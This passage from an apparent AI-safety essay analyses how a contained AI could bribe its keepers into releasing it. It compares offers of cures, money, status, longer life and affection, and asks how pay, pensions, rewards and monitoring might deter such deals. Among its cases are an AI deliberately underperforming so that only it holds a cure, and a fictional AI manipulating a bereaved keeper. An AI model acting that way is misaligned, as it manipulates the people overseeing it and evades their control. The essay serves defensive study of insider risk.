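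Suppose a contained AI designs a molecule that would stop the tumour in a keeper's father. Somebody still has to make it, find a safe dose, check that it doesn't destroy his liver, and give it to him. Those steps need equipment and people outside the AI's containment, and the people will want to know where the molecule came from. A more capable AI can greatly shorten the search for a drug, but it can do less to shorten the months it takes for a body to show whether the drug helps or harms. A very capable AI might predict the effects well enough to make the tests unnecessary, but the keeper would have to take the AI's word for that.

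An AI might be able to help a patient without any laboratory work, by recognising a rare disease that doctors had missed or noticing that a drug already sold for something else would treat the patient's disease. It could explain this in a paragraph, and a doctor might be able to act on it within days. A private offer of such help is the most believable one an AI could make soon, but it is also the easiest to match, because a specialist or another company's AI might give the same advice.

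The cures that only one AI could find are likely to be new drugs or gene therapies, which need the most work before anybody can use them. This is a difficulty for the argument's first premise, that the AI can supply what no employer can.

### Whether the employer could supply the cure

An *exclusive offer* is an offer of something the keeper cannot get from the employer, the market or the state. A cure from a contained AI may not be exclusive, even if the AI can produce it, because the employer runs the same AI. The employer can openly ask the AI for the cure, give it to the keeper's child, and then sell it to everybody else. A company with a cure for a common cancer would make a fortune, so if the AI offers a keeper one in private, she should wonder why her employer doesn't already have it.

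Perhaps nobody has asked the AI for a cure. A company might have its AI write software all day and never ask it about a rare childhood disease. In that case the keeper can suggest that somebody ask, and the AI has nothing exclusive to offer her.

The AI might instead be withholding the cure, having done deliberately poor work whenever its employer asked for one. The keeper could then get the cure only from the AI, for as long as it kept up the pretence and no rival system found the same cure. But the offer reveals the pretence to the keeper, and if she reports it, her employer learns that a cure may exist and that the AI has been hiding what it can do.

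The employer could then question the AI again, retrain it or try a different model, but all of these might fail or succeed too late. To the keeper, reporting the offer means risking her son's life on her employer's ability to extract the cure. She may be more willing to take that risk if several companies have AIs of similar ability, since one of the others may find the cure. If one company is far ahead of the rest, its AI could remain the only source of a cure for longer.

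The employer may also have a design for the cure, but the trials will take longer than the patient has to live. The AI is then privately offering the same untested drug. Accepting it would let the keeper get the drug without waiting for the trials, which doctors and regulators can sometimes allow themselves.

The employer's own safety rules are a harder problem. A company that distrusts its AI enough to contain it may well forbid anyone to use the AI's medical designs until outsiders have checked that they do only what the AI claims. The rule is sensible, but an employer would apply it most strictly to the most capable and least trusted AIs. Their keepers would be in the same position as Hippke and Learned's guard after his government had turned down the cure. If Cherkashin was right, Polyakov had much the same grievance.

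### An open medical route

Patients who cannot wait for a drug to be approved can already sometimes take it outside a trial, through what American regulators call *expanded access*. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative. The patient's doctor asks for the drug, the manufacturer has to agree to supply it, and the Food and Drug Administration has to judge that the possible benefit justifies the risk.

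An AI company could set up a similar route for its keepers' families. A keeper whose child was ill would go to a doctor who didn't work for the company. Staff with no power over the AI's permissions would present the case to the AI, and outside chemists would examine whatever it proposed before making it. The regulator would still have to agree. The AI would get nothing in return, because letting it bargain for extra computing power would be an open version of the trade Hippke and Learned feared.

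The notation from the first section shows roughly how much this would help. Let *q* be the chance that the open route saves the child, and *d*, as before, the chance that the AI keeps a private promise to do so. For the sake of the arithmetic, suppose that a promise kept means a child cured, and that *d* is 30% and *q* is 25%. If the open route uses the same drug that the AI is offering privately, it will mostly succeed in the same cases. In the extreme, where the private offer would have worked every time the open route did, accepting the bribe raises the child's chances by only 5 percentage points, and the keeper accepts when

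(*d* − *q*) × *B* > *L*.

Suppose instead that the employer pays for the best ordinary treatment, which has the same 25% chance but works independently of the AI's drug. The keeper can now try both, and the bribe adds

*d* × (1 − *q*) = 22.5 percentage points.

Generous health insurance would therefore leave three quarters of the original temptation, while access to the AI's own medical work would leave only one sixth. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of help does not depend on them. An employer gains most by openly offering the same medical help that the AI could offer in secret.

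The route would not protect the company completely. For a parent, *B* may be so large that even five percentage points are worth the risk. The doctors may also turn a drug down because it looks dangerous, which would leave the keeper as tempted as before and somewhat bitter. A prompt refusal with reasons, from people outside the company, would probably do less harm than a long silence from a manager.

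Whatever the doctors decide, the employer should move the keeper to other work while her child is seriously ill, on full pay and with her job held open. If she would lose money or her career by telling the employer about the illness, she will hide it, and the employer won't know that one of its keepers is desperate. If the treatment works, she should probably never work on the AI's permissions again, as after any other gift from the AI.

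Other patients could fairly ask why the children of AI company staff should come first. The company could open the route to anyone with the same medical need, but the keeper's child might then wait too long. Unlike most staff benefits, though, priority for keepers' families can also protect the people it pushes down the queue. If a release would endanger everybody, those patients are safer too when the people guarding the AI have less reason to make a private deal with it.

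## Wealth, status and personal favours

Money appeals to more people than a cure does, and an AI that could earn or steal large amounts could in theory keep raising its offer until the keeper gave in. This assumes that larger sums corrupt more people. Researchers have tested this with lost wallets, dice and a television show, and found that the size of the sum matters less than most people expect.

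### Wallets with more money in them

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant went to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, theatre or public office, told an employee he had found the wallet in the street, and left. The wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets had no money, and others had the local equivalent of $13.45.

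Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum of $94.15. Across those three countries, the rates were 46% for wallets without money, 61% for those with the smaller sum and 72% for those with the larger one.

When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results, only 18% correctly said that reporting would rise with the amount of money in the wallet. On average, the group expected reporting to fall from 73% for an empty wallet to 55% for the fullest. Of 279 leading academic economists, 29% were correct, but on average the economists also expected slightly fewer reports for the fullest wallet.

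Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the results, since security cameras and bystanders made no real difference. Cohn and colleagues suggest two other motives. One is concern for the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner. The other is that people dislike thinking of themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

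In the inequality *d* × *B* > *L*, a larger sum therefore raises both *B* and the guilt that forms part of *L*. Guilt seems to have grown faster than temptation up to $94, but it can't keep up forever. A keeper who would be ashamed to sell a password for a thousand dollars would probably be more ashamed to sell it for ten million, but not ten thousand times more ashamed.

Keeping a lost wallet resembles the easiest favour a keeper can do for an AI, because both require only silence. More than a quarter of employees kept silent even about wallets containing $94, though some may just have been lazy or busy. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries.

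### A television game with a £100,150 jackpot

Much larger sums were at stake on *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009. Each episode ended with two contestants secretly choosing to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant who expected the other to split could double her winnings by stealing.

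van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The average jackpot was £13,416, and about a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than a year's median pay. The largest was £100,150, which a trainee accountant took from a collection agent who had chosen to split.

For jackpots of up to £500, 73% of finalists chose to split. The share fell to about 45% for larger jackpots, but there was no clear sign of a further fall above £1,500, even for sums that could have changed contestants' lives.

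Contestants seem to have thought £500 too little to be worth looking greedy for, though it was more than the median weekly wage of £397. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". In the early episodes, before contestants knew what a normal jackpot was, they were more likely to split if the jackpot could have been much larger. What people consider serious money therefore depends partly on what they have recently seen. A keeper whose colleagues own shares worth millions may not be impressed by an offer that a prison officer would find very large.

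Finalists were also about 21 percentage points less likely to split if their opponent had earlier tried to vote them off the show. Only 28 finalists were in this position, so the figure is uncertain. But for jackpots above £1,500, resentment seems to have influenced finalists more than the size of the jackpot did.

The rules of the game allowed stealing, so contestants who stole broke no duty to an employer, and they made their choice in front of a television audience. A keeper who accepted a bribe would be doing something much worse, but would have a better chance of keeping it secret.

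### Larger rewards in the laboratory

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), the largest review of cheating experiments, covers 558 experiments and 44,050 choices. In three of the four kinds of task, participants report the result of a coin flip, a die roll or a set of number puzzles, and can earn more by lying. In the fourth, the *sender–receiver game*, one participant advises another on which of two options to choose. If the receiver believes a lie, the sender earns more and the receiver earns less.

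In 33 of the studies, experimenters randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward and kept everything else the same. Higher rewards produced more lying in sender–receiver games, but had no detectable effect in the other three tasks. Even in sender–receiver games, the studies that raised the reward most did not find the largest increase in lying.

Money mattered only in the sender–receiver game, which is the most like a bribe because it has an obvious victim. The results from the other games therefore offer limited reassurance about bribery. Across all the sender–receiver games, Gerlach and colleagues found that lying rose by about one percentage point with each extra dollar for the liar and fell by about one point with each extra dollar the receiver could lose. A keeper who can picture the people a release would hurt may therefore be harder to bribe.

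In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue that the review's average rates of lying are close to meaningless because the experiments differ so much. Nobody appeared to have lied in 14 of the coin-flip results, and 11 of those came from a single paper whose participants could win only a Lindt chocolate. Gerlach and colleagues accepted some corrections but replied that the difference they had reported between coin flips and die rolls hardly changed. The criticism applies less to the 33 comparisons of reward size, because each compares people doing the same task. A bigger worry is that Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results, in almost all their measures of dishonesty.

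Laboratory rewards are also small. Van den Assem and colleagues note that even the generous experiments rarely pay more than a few hundred dollars. The evidence covers sums from pocket money up to about £100,000, and nobody has tested $50 million. Over the range tested, larger amounts corrupt somewhat more people, if any. The averages may also reassure an employer too much, because an AI doesn't need most people to be bribable. More than half of the *Golden Balls* finalists who played for large jackpots chose to steal.

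### What American spies earned

Spies are a better comparison in one respect, because they betrayed real employers and risked prison. Intelligence officers often sort spies' motives into money, ideology, compromise (which includes coercion) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces this list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow found that money was the main motive in 55.4% of the cases they examined. That figure includes people who were arrested before they received any money. William Webster, then US Director of Central Intelligence, told a reporter that he knew of no traitor since 1986 who had wanted anything but money.

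*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) gives lower figures. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, and groups them by when they began.

| When they began | Money was a motive for |
|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 45% |
| 1990–2015 | 28% |

Money was still the most common motive in the last group, but divided loyalties were close behind at 22%. Part of the decline in money as a motive may come from a change in whom the authorities treat as a spy. Leaks, breaches of export controls and other offences outside traditional espionage made up 22% of the cases in the last group, compared with about 5% before, and people who leak secrets to a newspaper seldom expect payment.

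Herbig found that 68% of the spies who began after 1990 received no payment. The Federation of American Scientists (2008) reported that an earlier edition of her study put the figure at 80%. According to The Washington Times (2008), only five of the 37 spies in that edition who had begun since 1990 were known to have been paid. None of the 11 who had begun since 2000 received any money, though five had hoped for some.

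A quarter of the people in Herbig's most recent group were caught before they had passed on anything, which partly explains why so few got paid. Spies who began earlier sometimes earned far more. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who helped to betray Polyakov, began spying for Moscow in 1985 and received more than $2 million. But many people risked long prison sentences for modest sums, or for money they never received, so an employer can't assume that only a large sum would tempt its staff.

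These figures cover only known spies. They would omit someone who took a large payment, lived quietly and escaped suspicion, as well as the far larger number of officials who turned money down. The figures therefore suggest why known spies spied, but don't measure how likely anyone is to do so.

Herbig also found that 60% of the recent group had volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited some of the rest, and family or friends recruited the others. If keepers are at all similar, those who ask the AI for money first may be at least as common as those who receive an unexpected offer.

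### What fifty million dollars is worth to a keeper

An extra $1,000 usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists often represent this by treating a person's wellbeing, or *utility*, as the natural logarithm of their wealth. If a keeper has wealth *w* and receives a bribe *X*, her utility then rises by

ln(*w* + *X*) − ln(*w*) = ln(1 + *X*/*w*).

An offer of $50 million raises the utility of a keeper with $0.2 million by ln(251), or about 5.5. For a keeper with $5 million, the gain is ln(11), or about 2.4. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

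| Keeper's wealth | Gain from $5 million | Gain from $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| $1 million | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| $5 million | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| $20 million | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Under this formula, the strength of the temptation depends only on the ratio of the bribe to the keeper's wealth. The AI would have to offer $1.25 billion to the keeper who has $5 million to tempt her as strongly as $50 million would tempt the keeper who has $0.2 million. However, it could offer the poorer keeper just $5 million and still provide about 60% of the gain from $50 million.

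The formula is a convention, and real people do not follow it exactly. Its result also depends on what counts as wealth. A young engineer with few savings is richer than her bank balance suggests if she expects to earn millions over her career. Someone with gambling debts may have a high salary and still be desperate, and the formula does not work for a keeper who owes more than she owns. An employer therefore needs to know about a keeper's debts as well as her pay.

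High pay makes a money bribe less tempting, and perhaps already does so for some staff at AI laboratories, but it doesn't reduce the appeal of other bribes. A keeper with $5 million wants her dying daughter cured as much as a keeper with $0.2 million does. High pay also gives a keeper more to lose if her employer dismisses her.

Bribing a keeper with money also has practical problems. A contained AI has no money at hand, so it would have to get some from outside or promise to pay after its release. The keeper would then have to explain a new house or early retirement to colleagues who know her salary, and a court could confiscate whatever money was left.

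### Status and power

A capable AI might be able to give a keeper a scientific reputation, which money cannot easily buy. If it made a discovery and let her present it as her own, she could win prizes and promotion. The AI could do this without leaving its containment. The favour would also look like the ordinary help that her employer wants the AI to give, so it may be the hardest bribe for the employer to notice.

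Status would probably appeal most to people who already have enough money. A keeper with $5 million may care less about another million than about a colleague who keeps getting the credit. The evidence for this comes mainly from espionage. Ego is one of the four traditional motives for spying, and Herbig found that more of the recent spies had wanted recognition. Disgruntlement was also one of the more common motives, about as common as ingratiation, the wish to please someone. But none of these spies was choosing between fame and money, so we can't tell from their cases which would tempt a keeper more.

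Employers can give keepers some status themselves by promoting them, naming them on published work and treating their job as important. This will not satisfy everybody, because status is partly relative and only one person can be the most admired. But it removes an avoidable grievance, since keepers who are treated as clerks may want recognition from someone else.

A keeper who gained a reputation this way would also lose it, and probably her job, if anyone discovered where her ideas came from. The AI could later demand more from her by threatening to reveal the secret.

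Power is a less practical bribe. An AI might promise that, once free, it will let its keeper help govern the world, but it could deliver little of that power beforehand and might have no use for her afterwards. An ambitious keeper may still find it easy to justify accepting, since she can tell herself that she would govern better than the people now in charge.

### Many more years of life

A promise of long life, unlike most cures, could interest healthy people. A keeper of 60 who expects to live another 25 years might give up a great deal to live another 100. If the treatment also slowed her husband's ageing, she could see the offer as a chance to save her family as well as herself.

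High pay may even make an offer of extra years of life more attractive. Someone with a comfortable, interesting life has more to enjoy in those years, and economists generally find that richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of dying. A raise that halves the appeal of a money bribe might therefore leave the appeal of longevity unchanged or slightly increase it.

An offer to slow ageing is harder to verify than a cure for cancer. A tumour can shrink within weeks, whereas a keeper might have to wait decades to learn whether she was ageing more slowly. The AI could point to changes in her blood or in laboratory animals, but she would have to trust its interpretation of them. If she were healthy, she could also wait to see whether her employer's own use of the AI produced the same treatment. Miller's argument about people close to death applies much less to someone with 25 years to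 decide.

No experiment comes close to testing this offer. People spend heavily on doubtful anti-ageing products, which suggests that many would want a real treatment, but buying those products doesn't require them to betray anyone.

### A dead wife's return

In Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), a company's staff confine a highly capable AI called Prometheus. One of its keepers, Steve, has recently lost his wife. He gives in after Prometheus shows him a talking likeness of her and promises that she can come back to him in a living body if he helps.

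Steve already has the likeness, so it works partly like the unconditional gifts in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, which swayed people who had promised nothing in return. The living body is a bribe, because he gets it only if he breaks his duty. The likeness may also make the promise of a living body easier to believe, although it proves only that Prometheus can imitate her.

Prometheus's offer to bring back Steve's wife is far harder for others to match than an offer of money. His employer can give him compassionate leave but cannot bring her back. Another company's AI might produce a likeness of her from the same photographs and recordings, but Steve won't want it if he has come to believe that Prometheus's version is really his wife.

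That belief also changes how Steve sees his own conduct. If he thinks the likeness is his wife and not a clever imitation, he sees himself as rescuing her from a machine in which other people have decided to keep her, rather than selling his employer's secrets for comfort. He then has the same principled reasons for breaking the rules as Heinz, the husband in Kohlberg's story, so reminding him of his contract would do little good.

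The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how many bereaved people would give way. Some widowers would find such a likeness horrifying. Steve's employer could protect him by moving him to other work after his wife's death, just as it should move a parent whose child is seriously ill. A keeper who has lost nobody but has gradually become fond of the AI itself would be harder to protect, because no bereavement would alert her employer and she may not notice the change herself.

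### Prison staff who grew attached to prisoners

Some prison staff have given in to prisoners they became attached to. Prisoners, like a contained AI, depend on their keepers for almost everything and see the same people day after day. They usually have little to offer in return.

In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility in northern New York. The state's Inspector General published an investigation the following year. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in a tailor shop, had become close to both men and brought them tools. She told investigators that she had enjoyed the attention and the thought of a different life. She had also agreed to drive them away after the escape but did not turn up.

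A prison officer, Gene Palmer, did smaller favours for Matt, who gave him paintings and information about other prisoners. Palmer also passed on a package from Mitchell with tools hidden in it, though he said he did not know about them. He may never have intended to help anybody escape, but once he was used to exchanging favours with a prisoner, one more did not seem to require much thought.

Mitchell wanted the relationship and knew she was breaking the rules for it, whereas Palmer seems to have thought of his exchanges as minor and useful to his work. A rule against accepting gifts might have stopped Palmer if his managers had enforced it, but stopping Mitchell would have required somebody to notice the relationship and move her. She also never arrived with the car, which shows that a person may do a great deal out of affection and still refuse the final step.

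The Baltimore case involved more people and much more money. In April 2013, federal prosecutors in Maryland announced charges against 25 people, including 13 female officers at the Baltimore City Detention Center. The prosecutors alleged that officers had smuggled phones and drugs for a gang, the Black Guerilla Family, and that several had sexual relationships with its members. According to the indictment, four officers had become pregnant by one of the gang's leaders, Tavon White, who later pleaded guilty to racketeering.

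Because the smuggling was also profitable, nobody can say how many of these officers would have done it for affection or money alone. The two motives may have strengthened each other. An officer paid by a man she loved could think of the money as support from a partner, which may have made it feel less like a bribe.

Both investigations began after something had gone badly wrong, so they describe staff who gave in and not the many who work with prisoners for decades without doing so. Prisoners are also human, and can offer a physical relationship that an AI cannot. But the AI could be better company in other ways, since it would never be tired or bored, and many people already grow fond of much less capable chatbots. The prison cases show that affection can lead trained staff to break serious rules, but not how often an AI would have the same effect.

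### The offers compared

The table compares the five main offers. "Moral cover" means how easily the keeper could believe that accepting was the decent thing to do.

| | Cure | Money | Status | Long life | Affection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclusivity** | High, unless the employer opens its own medical route | Low | Medium | High, until others have the treatment | High for a lost person, lower for ordinary company |
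| **Urgency** | High if someone is dying | Low, except for pressing debts | Low | Low for healthy people | Medium, and higher in grief |
| **Reversibility** | None once the cure is complete | High, since a court can confiscate it | High, since exposure destroys it | Low for a single treatment, high for repeated doses | High, since the AI can withdraw it |
| **Moral cover** | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium, and stronger if family members benefit | Strong if the keeper believes he is rescuing someone |
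| **Ease of hiding** | Low, since other people must make and give the drug | Low once the keeper spends it | High | High for some years | High at first |
| **Dependence on what the keeper already has** | Needs an ill person, and wealth hardly matters | Strong, since wealth reduces its appeal | Greater appeal to the overlooked | Greater appeal to older and perhaps richer people | Greater appeal to the lonely and bereaved |

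The entries on moral cover for cures and money are the best supported, by experiments from Tetlock and colleagues, although those experiments did not test bribes. The wallet experiment also suggests that people feel worse about taking larger sums. Money is reversible because the law allows it to be confiscated.

There is less evidence on affection. The prison cases support the claim that a keeper may break rules for someone she cares about, but the table's other entries on affection are judgements. The entries on status are also judgements, although some evidence from espionage suggests that status appeals to people who feel overlooked. Almost all the entries on long life are judgements too. The claim that wealth weakens a money bribe rests on a standard assumption about utility, and no study has tested the claim on people guarding anything as important as an AI.

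Ranking the offers by how tempting they are overall is also a judgement. For a parent with a dying child, a believable cure is probably the most tempting by a wide margin. Most keepers, most of the time, have no loved one who is dying, and for them affection may be a greater danger than a fortune. It can grow out of ordinary work, the AI needs no resources to offer it, and it is the offer a keeper is least likely to recognise as a bribe.

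## Why a salary may not hold

The simplest defence against bribery is to pay keepers so well that they would hate to lose their jobs. Economists formalised this idea in the 1970s, and governments have since tried paying police, customs officers and other officials more. It can work, but the standard calculation assumes that a corrupt official who is caught loses the bribe as well as the job.

### How much extra pay keeps a keeper honest

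The calculation compares what a keeper can expect from refusing a bribe with what she can expect from taking it. It goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which was about police, auditors and other officials who might sell their cooperation.

If she refuses, she earns *w* over the rest of her career. If she accepts a bribe worth *b* and her employer finds out, she loses both the job and the bribe, and earns *v* somewhere else. If her employer never finds out, she has *w* + *b*. Let *p* be the probability of detection. Refusing is at least as good as accepting when

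*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*).

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*w* from both sides leaves *pw* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and dividing by *p* gives

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is her *wage premium*, the part of her pay that she could not earn elsewhere and would lose if dismissed. She would usually receive a bribe once but a salary every month, so *w* and *v* have to cover her whole remaining career. Comparing a bribe with one year's pay would make the required salary look far too high.

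If the chance of detection is 90%, an employer has to pay a premium of about $111,000 to deter a $1 million bribe, or about $111 million to deter a $1 billion bribe. Spread over twenty years, the $111,000 is about $5,600 a year, ignoring interest. The premium has to equal the bribe if the chance of detection is 50%, and has to be nine times the bribe if it is 10%. An employer who can detect most bribes therefore doesn't need to pay much extra.

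Because the premium makes the job unusually desirable, Becker and Stigler suggested charging new officials an entry fee equal to the premium, which they would earn back by staying honest. In theory, the government could then save money by catching very few corrupt officials and charging an enormous fee. But Olken points out in *Corruption Lecture* that the government would be tempted to dismiss honest officials and sell their jobs again.

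Private employers rarely charge such fees. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, think the best explanations are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. They also consider giving the money to a charity when an employee misbehaves, so that the employer gains nothing from a false accusation. But the employer could still threaten a false accusation to make the employee work harder or accept less pay.

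### A benefit that survives dismissal

Now suppose that the AI has cured the keeper's son by the time her employer finds out. She loses her job, but he stays well. Accepting is therefore worth *v* + *b* if her employer detects it and *w* + *b* if not, and refusing is at least as good when

*w* ≥ *b* + *pv* + (1 − *p*)*w*,

which simplifies to

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*/*p*.

The table gives the premium that a benefit worth $1 million requires in each case.

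| Chance of detection | The keeper loses the benefit if caught | The keeper keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 90% | $111,000 | $1.11 million |
| 99% | $10,100 | $1.01 million |
| 100% | Nothing | $1 million |

The premium a keeper needs is always larger, by exactly the value of the benefit, if she can keep the benefit after being caught. Perfect monitoring removes the need for any premium if she would lose the benefit, but if she would keep it, her employer still has to pay a premium of $1 million, because monitoring can only ensure that she loses her job for taking the cure.

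The value *b* of a cure is the amount of money that would matter as much to the keeper as the cure does, and there may be no such amount. Many parents would give up their job to save their child, so even certain dismissal would not deter them.

The premium is smaller if the keeper doubts that the AI will keep its promise. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will deliver, a benefit worth $10 million to her counts as $1 million. The formula also leaves out guilt, so a conscientious keeper needs less extra pay than the formula gives.

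### Prison, pensions and rewards

Dismissal doesn't have to be the only penalty. If *F* is the amount a keeper would pay to avoid the other penalties that follow detection, the condition for an irrevocable benefit becomes

*w* − *v* + *F* ≥ *b*/*p*.

Suppose she would pay $600,000 to avoid prison and would also lose $500,000 in unvested shares if caught. Her employer would then need to pay her only about $11,000 extra to deter her from accepting a benefit worth $1 million.

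In practice, *F* is smaller than it looks. A company can usually dismiss a keeper on weaker evidence than a court needs to convict her, so she may lose her job but never go to prison. In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001), the best fine for bribery is the largest possible one, but nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. The model assumes that the crime doesn't increase the offender's ability to pay, which the paper notes would be true if the gain were not money. A cure is not money, so it leaves a court nothing extra to take.

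A high salary deters bribery less as a keeper nears retirement, because she has less future pay to lose. If her job pays $50,000 a year more than any other she could get, being dismissed with twenty years to go would lose her $1 million, but being dismissed at the start of her final year would lose her only $50,000. A large deferred pension that she would forfeit for misconduct solves this problem by giving her a strong reason to stay honest until she retires. Johnsen and Marcus (2020) apply this kind of reasoning to American police in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*.

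The law limits how far employers can use pensions in this way. American federal employees generally forfeit theirs only for crimes such as treason and espionage, so a conviction for bribery alone may leave the pension untouched. Private employers often can't take back benefits that staff have earned. An AI company can more easily withhold shares that a keeper receives only after several more years of work, so these shares work much like a pension she can lose.

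An employer could also pay a reward *R* to any keeper who reports an offer. A keeper who reports is certain to get the reward, whereas one who accepts the bribe loses her premium only if the employer catches her. For an irrevocable benefit, the condition becomes *p*(*w* − *v*) + *R* ≥ *b*. At a 90% chance of detection, a $500,000 reward deters bribery as much as a premium of about $556,000. It is also much cheaper, because the employer pays the premium to every keeper but the reward only to those who report an offer.

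Polinsky and Shavell warn that rewarding officials for reporting crimes encourages them to frame innocent people. A keeper might similarly coax the AI into offering her a bribe so that she could report it. Complete records of their conversations would expose most such attempts. The employer would still have to pay promptly for genuine reports, or keepers would stop making them.

### When release weakens the employer

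All these penalties depend on somebody still being able to impose them after the release. That is safe to assume if a keeper has only left an entry out of a report. But if she has given the AI wide access to outside systems, it might destroy the evidence, help her disappear or leave her employer unable to dismiss anyone.

Let *s* be the probability that her employer can still punish her. The chance that she is punished for accepting the bribe then falls from *p* to *ps*. If *p* is 90% and *s* is 50%, deterring a $1 million money bribe takes a premium of $1.22 million, eleven times as much as before. Deterring an irrevocable benefit of the same value takes $2.22 million.

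If a release ruined the company, the keeper would lose her well-paid job even if nobody learned what she had done, and her remaining shares could become worthless. But a keeper who expects the AI to look after her may not care much about either loss.

Evidence from Hong Kong suggests that people do respond to doubts about future punishment. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) compares 90 government departments between 1974 and 2019, using records from the city's anti-corruption commission. The records included 41,540 complaints, which led to 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions of officials. The departments were all in one city, so they faced the same courts and investigators.

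When a Hong Kong department's average salary rose by 10%, prosecutions fell by about 2% and convictions by 10–18% over the next one to three years. The total value of the bribes that its staff took or asked for fell by 4–5%. But this relationship disappeared in the years before and just after Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. Enforcement did not change, but Bris and colleagues found signs that the public feared it might. The relationship reappeared once people realised that the rules still applied.

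These officials only suspected that the investigators might lose their power. A keeper considering a major release would have a better reason to expect this, because she would be helping to cause it.

### Where higher pay worked and where it failed

Hong Kong had a strong anti-corruption commission for the whole period. Studies of places with weaker enforcement give much less consistent results.

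Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2002), in *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, compared developing countries and found less corruption where civil servants earned more relative to factory workers. The effect was modest. According to Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2023), in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, an earlier version of the study estimated that paying officials twice the average private wage was associated with a drop of 0.5 points on a six-point corruption scale. Van Rijckeghem and Weder calculated that eliminating corruption would require paying civil servants three to seven times the factory wage. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a corrupt government may have no money for salaries, or may pay badly because it expects its officials to take bribes.

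They also tested two explanations of how pay might keep officials honest. In the first, officials weigh a bribe against the job they could lose, as in Becker and Stigler's calculation. In the second, they take bribes only until they have what they consider a fair income, so a fair wage is enough. The second would be good news for employers, but a wage several times what factory workers earn is hard to call merely fair.

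In Buenos Aires, higher salaries seemed to reduce corruption only alongside audits. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) examines the prices that the city's public hospitals paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996–97. The supplies were identical, so a hospital that paid more than others was probably wasting money or hiding a bribe. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, when buyers expected the closest scrutiny. They then rose slightly, but stayed 10% below their original level.

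Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared hospitals by how much their buyers earned relative to what similar people could expect elsewhere. Higher pay made no clear difference while scrutiny was most intense. In the later phase, when audits continued but buyers feared them less, 10% higher pay was associated with prices more than 2% lower. Olken considers the result perhaps convincing, but probably not definitive.

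The pattern fits Becker and Stigler's formula. Extra pay matters most when the chance of detection is moderate, because nobody needs a premium to stay honest when detection is nearly certain, and no affordable premium is enough when it is very unlikely. If a bribe can't be taken back, however, extra pay would matter most when detection was certain, because losing the job would be the keeper's main reason to refuse. An AI company therefore shouldn't conclude from the Buenos Aires evidence that good monitoring makes good pay unnecessary.

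Audits also have limits. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. His team dug samples out of the finished roads, checked local prices and wages, and compared the real cost with what the village had reported. In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of the money for the main road materials and labour was missing, and 19.2% was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming.

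The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were errors in procedure or paperwork, such as missing receipts, rather than proof of theft. Village officials also responded to the audits by giving more of the paid work to relatives, which the auditors didn't check. For a keeper, *p* is therefore the chance that her employer learns enough to dismiss her, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody reads her logs.

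A large pay rise for police in Ghana appears to have made corruption worse. The government doubled their salaries in July 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, and left other officials' pay unchanged. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang) uses records from more than 2,000 truck journeys between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Drivers wrote down what they paid at every checkpoint, and they paid an average of 27 bribes per trip. Only drivers whose papers were in order took part, so the police had little excuse to demand a fine.

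Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared Ghana's police with its customs officers and with police across the border, neither of whom had received the pay rise. After the rise, the Ghanaian police put 19% more effort into collecting bribes, and the amount they took at each stop rose by 25–28%. They got bribes less often but took more money in total. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think this most likely happened because the rise changed the officers' idea of what income someone in their position deserved. In their model, the rise might also have had no effect, because higher pay gives an officer no reason to refuse a bribe if he can't lose his job for taking it.

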